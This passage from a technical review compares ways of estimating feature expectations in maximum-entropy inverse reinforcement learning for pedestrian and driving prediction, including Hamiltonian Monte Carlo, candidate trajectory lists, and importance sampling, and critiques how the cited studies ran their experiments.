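These figures need some care because, as Martinez-Baselga and colleagues note, people usually stick with a decision, so many of the test cases begin after the choice. The goal is also the person's position 4.8 seconds later, which can reveal the side. With goals 9.6 seconds ahead, the network's accuracy fell to 88.1 per cent, while the shortest path's barely changed, at 76.3 per cent. None of the simple rules had learned weights or a term for keeping clear of people, so the comparison doesn't show that a well-fitted trajectory cost would predict the class less accurately than the network.

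The way a program describes the classes also affects accuracy. The network did well when the description recorded how a path differs from the straight line to the goal. When the description recorded whether the path passes each person on the left or right, accuracy fell to 74.9 per cent, below that of the shortest path. A mixture model with a weight on the passing side might be similarly sensitive to the choice of class features.

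In a laboratory with five people walking, a robot using the network passed behind people in 67 per cent of encounters that weren't head-on. A planner that favours fast progress did so in 40 per cent, and participants rated it lower for comfort. Someone who lets others go first may be following a courtesy that the cost terms for acceleration and distance don't capture, and fitting their weights to this behaviour would bias them. But the network doesn't output cost weights for movement. The planner that follows the chosen path still needs weights for speed, acceleration and turning, and these don't come from the recordings.

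## How do weights learned from modes compare with weights learned from samples?

Correcting the modes with matrices of second derivatives is one way to account for the spread in people's trajectories. A more direct way is to generate many trajectories and average their features. Two studies compared modes with larger sets of trajectories on the same recordings, and in both the larger sets led to better predictions. But both studies also changed other parts of the method, so neither shows how much of the improvement comes from a better estimate of E[f].

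### Sampling one class at a time

Kretzschmar and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes each new trajectory from the previous one. We can picture the trajectory as a ball on a landscape whose height is the cost. The ball has a position x, which is the list of control points, and a momentum u with one entry for each number in x. An update works as follows:

1. Draw a new momentum from a standard normal distribution.
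2. Let the ball roll for a while, computing its motion in small steps from the gradient of the cost.
3. Let E be the cost plus ½uᵀu at the start of the roll, and E′ the same sum at the end. Accept the new position with probability min(1, exp(E − E′)). Otherwise keep the old trajectory and count it again.

If the program computed the motion exactly, E would stay constant and the program would accept every new position. Step 3 compensates for the errors of the small steps. This step needs only differences in cost, so the partition function never appears. The program does need the gradient, so every feature has to be differentiable.

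A sampler that shifted the control points at random would mostly propose jerky trajectories and reject nearly all of them, unless the shifts were tiny. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can move the control points much further in one update because it uses the gradient of the cost to keep the trajectories smooth.

The sampler still rarely crosses from one way of passing to another. In the doorway example, where either person can wait for the other, a chain of updates that starts with one person waiting may never reach trajectories where the other waits. Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore start a separate chain from the mode of each homotopy class they consider. If the search for modes misses a class, no chain starts there, and the samples may miss it too.

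Starting at the mode also affects the result if the chains are short. In a direction in which the cost is quadratic, the average excess cost after n exactly computed updates is

½(1 − cos²ⁿφ),

where φ is the rolling time multiplied by the square root of the cost's curvature. With φ = 0.1, the samples have only 10 per cent of the correct variance after ten updates, 63 per cent after 100 and 95 per cent after 300. If all 72 free numbers of the two people in the corridor behaved like this, the average excess cost would be 3.4, 23 and 34, compared with a true value of 36. With no updates at all, the estimate is simply the mode. A chain that stops too early therefore has the same kind of bias as the single-mode approximation, only less of it.

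This is a practical concern because fast wiggles raise a trajectory's cost much more steeply than slow drifts to one side. The wiggles force the program to take very small steps to follow the ball accurately. Unless it takes a great many steps, φ is small for the drifts, and the chain needs many updates to explore them. Kretzschmar and colleagues don't report how many updates their chains made.

Even a few samples are useful once a chain has run long enough. In the corridor example, the cost of a single true sample typically differs from the average cost by about 6, while the mode's cost differs by 36.

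### Predicting pedestrians

Kretzschmar and colleagues compared their method with three others. The 2012 method of Kuderer and colleagues puts a point mass at each mode. The other two, the social forces model and reciprocal velocity obstacles, compute people's motion from moment to moment. In reciprocal velocity obstacles, each person avoids velocities that would lead to a collision and expects others to do the same.

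The experiments used two sets of recordings. In the first, a motion capture system tracked four people as they walked around a room of about 11 by 8 metres for an hour. The experimenters had them memorise newspaper articles posted at numbered places, to distract them from walking. At a signal, they all walked to the next article at once, so they often had to avoid each other. This produced 81 composite trajectories. The second set, recorded by Pellegrini and colleagues, covers 12 minutes at a hotel entrance and has 71 composite trajectories with three to five pedestrians each.

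The comparison used five-fold cross-validation. Each method was trained on four fifths of each set and tested on the remaining fifth, with each fifth serving once as the test data. All methods used the same features and received each person's last recorded position as the goal, which makes prediction easier than it would be for a robot that has to infer where people are going.

On both sets, the sampled model had the smallest mismatch between predicted and observed features and the smallest distance between predicted and real positions over the next four seconds. Kretzschmar and colleagues show these results in charts and don't give the numbers.

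Kretzschmar and colleagues acknowledge that the feature comparison favours their own method, because the others don't explicitly optimise the feature match. This applies especially to the point-mass method, which matches the features of the weighted modes to the demonstrations, so its averages over the full distribution will usually be off. It applies less to the two moment-to-moment models, because Kretzschmar and colleagues tuned those models' parameters to reduce the same mismatch.

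The distance error, which they consider a fair comparison, is fairer, but it also depends heavily on predicting the right homotopy class. If a model predicts that a pedestrian will go left and the pedestrian goes right, the error can reach a metre even if the model is exactly right about how people accelerate.

### Could people tell the difference?

In a kind of Turing test, ten people watched 40 animated runs each and judged whether the motion was human or computer-generated. The runs came in equal shares from real recordings and from three of the models:

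| Source of the run | Judged human |
|---|---|
| Real pedestrians | 79% |
| Sampled model | 68% |
| Point-mass method | 40% |
| Social forces | 35% |

Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments. The sampled model's advantage over the other two is large, and Kretzschmar and colleagues found it statistically significant. The 5-point difference between the point-mass method and social forces could easily be due to chance. Even the 11-point gap between the sampled model and real pedestrians isn't much larger than chance could produce.

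The point-mass method may have done poorly because, as they argue, underestimated features push it towards unlikely classes. In one of their illustrations, which compares predictions for the same four pedestrians, it does predict very unlikely ways of passing, but one illustration doesn't show how often this happened. Counting how often each method predicted the class people actually chose would have tested the explanation directly.

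We also can't tell from the experiments whether sampling caused the improvement, because the new method adds the mixture model too. If people in the recordings tended to keep to one side, the mixture model's class weights could capture that habit even if θ were learned from the modes. A simple test would have kept the mixture model and learned θ twice, once from the modes and once from the samples.

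How the motion looks on screen may matter too. In the illustration, the sampled model's predictions vary from run to run, as real trajectories do. If the participants also saw samples, slight irregularities may have made the predicted motion look human. Adding such irregularities to the point-mass predictions would have shown whether the improvement came from the weights or from the way the model generates motion. The robot doesn't benefit from this realism, because it follows a mode.

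All this evidence comes from closely connected researchers. Kretzschmar helped develop the point-mass method, so he and his colleagues probably used a competent version of it, but their comparison wasn't independent. Kuderer, who led the 2012 work, also describes a Turing test of pedestrian models in his dissertation. The weights that real pedestrians use are unknown, so better predictions don't establish that the sampled weights are closer to them.

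### Choosing from a list of candidates

Researchers who study driving often avoid Monte Carlo chains by giving the learning program a list of candidate trajectories x₁, …, x_K for each scene. They then estimate the feature expectation as

E[f] ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ f(xᵢ), with wᵢ = exp(−θᵀf(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(−θᵀf(xⱼ)).

Averaging over a list of candidate trajectories resembles the multi-mode approximation, but most candidates aren't the best in their homotopy class. Each class can contain hundreds of candidates, so their average includes some of the spread within the class. If the list stays fixed during learning, the program computes the candidates' features only once, and each weight update needs only a weighted average of those features.

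The list replaces an integral over all trajectories, however, and every candidate counts equally in the sum. Where the candidates are dense, the model behaves as if more trajectories existed. If q(x) is their density, the method fits the model

p(x) ∝ q(x) exp(−θᵀf(x)).

So the learned weights describe how the drivers differ from the candidates. Suppose drivers deviate from the centre of their lane by y metres, the only feature is y², and its true weight is 4. Their deviations then have a standard deviation of 0.35 metres. With many demonstrations and a long list of candidates, we would learn the following weights:

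| How the candidates are spread | Learned weight (true value 4) |
|---|---|
| Evenly across a wide road | 4 |
| Normally, with standard deviation 1 m | 3.5 |
| Normally, with standard deviation 0.5 m | 2 |
| Normally, with standard deviation 0.35 m | 0 |

In the last row, the candidates are already spread like the drivers, so the program learns a weight of zero, as if drivers didn't care where they are in the lane. A sampler designed to produce realistic driving can therefore hide drivers' preferences. If the candidates were even closer to the centre, the weight would be negative.

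### Candidates from a planner

*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) takes its candidate trajectories from a planner for automated cars. At each stage, the planner tries many accelerations and steering movements from every state it has reached, evaluating them in parallel on a graphics processor. The number of possible continuations would otherwise grow exponentially, so the planner discards redundant states with low reward. About 4,000 trajectories remain in each planning cycle, including lane changes, swerves and emergency stops.

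They treat the planned trajectories closest to the human drive as the demonstrations. This ensures that the demonstrated behaviour is among the candidates, but it leaves out whatever the planner can't reproduce. If no candidate is close enough, they drop that planning cycle from the training data.

The planner prunes each list using the weights it has at the time. Rosbach and colleagues recorded lists with random weights and expert-tuned weights, then learned from these stored lists. If the initial weights already penalise sharp steering, the planner tends to discard trajectories with sharp steering, which has an effect like that of the narrow distributions in the table. Rosbach and colleagues suggest making new lists as the weights improve, to speed up learning. That would remove the dependence on the initial weights, but not the effect of the pruning itself, since the sum has no correction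 for discarded trajectories.

Rosbach and colleagues tested the learned weights on separate stretches of road, with 12 features and no other traffic. Starting from random weights, learning reduced the average distance between the best planned trajectory and the human drive by 73 per cent on straight sections and 43 per cent on curves. Starting from the expert's weights, the reductions were 22 and 4 per cent. The expert's weights are the more demanding baseline, and learning improved on them only slightly on curves, although the distance also varied less from one cycle to the next. They don't report learning times and didn't test weights learned from a single optimised trajectory.

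### Thirty candidates for each driver

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a much shorter list of candidate trajectories. They assume that a driver chooses among a few plans, each defined by a target speed and a lane. There are 11 target speeds, from 5 m/s below the current speed to 5 m/s above it, and up to three lanes. A polynomial curve joins the car's current state to each target over five seconds, which gives around 30 candidates.

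Huang and colleagues run each candidate trajectory through a simulation of the recorded traffic. Cars that the new trajectory would impede brake according to a standard car-following model, and one feature adds up their braking. When the other cars instead kept to their recorded paths, the learned model fitted the training data slightly better but predicted less well. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because some possible manoeuvres end in a simulated crash if the other cars don't react, so these manoeuvres contribute too little to the partition function. Wrong predictions about the consequences bias the weights, even though the list of manoeuvres is the same in both cases.

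Human driving was also rougher than the smooth candidate trajectories. If the recordings contain more jerk than any candidate, no weight can make the averages match, and the program keeps lowering the penalty on jerk until it becomes a reward. Huang and colleagues replaced each recording with a smooth polynomial that has the same start and end. This makes the features comparable but removes the small irregularities that a sampled expectation is meant to account for, so their method is closer to learning from modes than it seems.

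One test used 100 vehicles on a highway in the United States. The error in each scene was the distance between the real car's final position and the closest endpoint among the three most probable candidate trajectories. It averaged 2.07 metres with separate weights for each driver and 2.68 metres with the same weights for everyone. A pair of standard rule-based models had an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant velocity gave 4.99 metres. These last two methods made only one prediction per scene, so the comparison favours the learned weights.

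Some of the remaining error comes from the spacing of the candidate trajectories. Their target speeds are 1 m/s apart, so neighbouring candidates in the same lane end 2.5 metres apart. Always picking the nearest candidate would still give an average error of about 0.6 metres.

The advantage of personal weights is probably smaller than it looks, because the test data overlap with the training data. Huang and colleagues cut each car's 50 to 70 seconds of driving into 50 segments of five seconds, so the segments must overlap. They chose 35 at random for training and tested on the other 15, so most test segments share about four seconds with a training segment from the same driver.

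Learning from 35 segments took about 18 minutes per driver on an ordinary processor. Nearly all of that time went to simulating candidates, which took about 30 seconds for every 30 candidates. Huang and colleagues note that running the simulations in parallel would be much faster.

They criticise the single-mode approximation because real drivers can be suboptimal and can have several good options, and because optimising long trajectories takes time, but they didn't include the approximation in their experiments. They also caution that their learned reward only scores candidates from their own list and may not work as an ordinary reward function. The same caution applies to a planner that searches for the best trajectory of any shape, since it may find a low-cost one unlike anything on the list.

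### A comparison with the single mode

Wu and colleagues ran the single-mode approximation alongside their candidate method. To make the candidate trajectories, they first search for collision-free paths, using simulated forces that pull the car towards the lane centre and push it away from obstacles. A steering controller then smooths the paths. For each path, they compute the fastest speed profile the car can physically manage and add variations around it. When two cars are about to meet, they make separate speed profiles for yielding and for going first.

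On the roundabout recordings, the average distance between predicted and real trajectories was 0.21 metres in free driving and 0.066 metres in merging, compared with 0.29 and 0.14 metres for the single mode. The candidate method also did better when Wu and colleagues applied the learned weights to new roads:

| | New roads, free driving | New roads, merging | Learning time, free driving | Learning time, merging |
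|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 0.74 m | 0.072 m | 6 min | 5 min |
| Single mode | 0.89 m | 0.17 m | 1,800 min | 1,260 min |
| Laplace approximation | 0.90 m | 0.16 m | 60 min | 90 min |
| Guided cost learning | 46.70 m | 4.69 m | 40 min | 30 min |

Guided cost learning, the method in the last row, also uses samples, but it learns both the cost and the driving policy with neural networks. Its poor results show that sampling doesn't guarantee good predictions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the method had too little training data.

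The real trajectories were also more probable under the weights from the candidate method. In free driving the log-likelihood was −239, compared with −399 for the single mode, and in merging it was −516 compared with −802. However, these values were calculated with the same kind of candidate list that the candidate method uses in training. The single-mode loop also doesn't learn the overall scale of the weights, which strongly affects the likelihood. Multiplying its weights by one number, chosen on the training data, would have shown how much of the gap comes from scale and how much from the ratios between the weights.

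Distances don't depend on the scale, but another step in the candidate method makes the improvement hard to interpret. Before learning, Wu and colleagues divide the range of feature values into bins and resample the list so that each bin holds about the same number of candidates. The error in free driving fell from 0.29 to 0.21 metres with this step but only to 0.26 without it, so more than half of the improvement came from the resampling.

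Redistribution changes the model being fitted. In the lane example, giving each range of y² the same number of candidates would produce a weight of 8 instead of 4. With ten free numbers instead of one, and the sum of their squares as the feature, the weight would be 0.8. Wu and colleagues took the idea of redistribution from Bobu and colleagues' work on LESS. If people choose as LESS assumes, the redistributed list may describe them better than the maximum entropy model does. In that case, the improvement isn't evidence that the single mode estimates E[f] badly.

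In the merging test, redistribution improved the log-likelihood from −557 to −516 but slightly increased the distance error, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres. Almost all of the advantage over the single mode must therefore come from something other than redistribution. It could come from the better estimate of the spread, or from the list always including both yielding and going first, while a single optimised trajectory represents only one of these decisions.

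Wu and colleagues report learned weights only for their own method, so readers cannot check whether the single mode distorted the ratios between weights as theory predicts. In merging, for instance, their method gave jerk only 0.7 per cent of the weight of acceleration along the road, and it would be useful to compare this with the ratio learned from the single mode. None of the comparisons between modes and larger sets described here changes the estimate of E[f] while keeping the class model, the features and the scoring the same.

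### Why the single mode was so slow

The single-mode loop computes one trajectory per demonstration instead of a long list, but it took 30 hours in free driving, 300 times as long as the candidate method. It has to solve a new optimisation problem for every demonstration after every change to the weights, whereas Wu and colleagues generate their candidates once, which takes about a minute for the whole training set.

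However, the size of the gap depends on the optimiser. With 80 training demonstrations, 1,800 minutes comes to 22.5 minutes per demonstration. If the loop took 30 updates, as Kuderer's highway loop did, each optimisation would have taken 45 seconds. Kuderer's optimiser took less than 0.7 seconds for a robot passing two obstacles. Planning a car's trajectory through a roundabout may well be harder, but starting each optimisation from the previous result would probably save a lot of time.

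Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is slower than using the modes alone, because it has to find the modes and then run a chain from each one. In the motion capture experiment, each round of cross-validation trained on about 65 composite trajectories, and the learning curves run for 60 updates of the weights. Even with only one class per encounter, that would require 3,900 chains. If a chain made 300 updates of ten small steps each, it would compute the gradient 3,000 times, probably far more often than the optimiser that found its starting point. This is practical when learning can run overnight. A fixed list of trajectories is much faster, but only because somebody has already chosen which trajectories to consider.

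### Correcting for how the candidates arose

If we know the density q(x) from which the candidates came, we can remove its influence by dividing each candidate's weight by it:

wᵢ ∝ exp(−θᵀf(xᵢ)) / q(xᵢ).

This is called importance sampling. In the lane example, it recovers the true weight of 4 for any of the distributions in the table, given enough candidates. It works poorly if q is very small where the model's probability is high, because a few rare candidates then dominate the average.

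*Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner, 2022) applies this correction to several cars that plan together. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions and spends more computation on the promising ones. It then chooses each action at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's expected reward. Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory gives q. Kurzer and colleagues generate new samples as the weights change, to keep them close to the trajectories that are likely under the current model.

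The correction is incomplete for continuous actions. It accounts for the choice between actions that the search explored, but not for how the search came to explore them. If the search tried ten gentle manoeuvres and one sharp one, the formula doesn't correct for the surplus of gentle ones.

Kurzer and colleagues report that the learned rewards perform at least as well as a manually tuned one. But the same planner generated both the demonstrations and the samples, so the samples were unusually well suited to the demonstrations. Human driving would be a harder test, because people drive in ways that the planner would never generate.

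### Spread in a crowd

Sampling or approximating the spread is harder in a crowd, since every pedestrian adds more variables and more ways to pass. To avoid sampling whole composite trajectories directly, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, approximate the cost at each moment by a quadratic function, which gives each person's next action a normal distribution. A game-theoretic solver generates trajectories from these distributions, and the method compares their features with those of the recorded trajectories. Each person has separate weights, whereas everyone shares a single cost in the model of Kretzschmar and colleagues.

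The covariance of the actions comes from inverting the matrix of second derivatives. The inversion often fails because people mostly walk in straight lines at a steady speed, and the approximated cost has almost no curvature for such motion. Chandra and colleagues adjust the matrix to make it invertible. They acknowledge that this makes the model's behaviour less random and loses some accuracy.

On recordings from a busy university intersection, their method was more than twice as accurate as learning one set of weights for everyone. It ranked first among the methods they compared there, and third on sparser crowds. These results support giving people separate weights, but the experiments didn't compare weights learned from samples with weights learned from modes. The numerical adjustment also makes the model's spread depend partly on the computation, not only on how much pedestrians vary.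 The more the adjustment reduces the spread, the closer the average features come to those of a single most likely trajectory.
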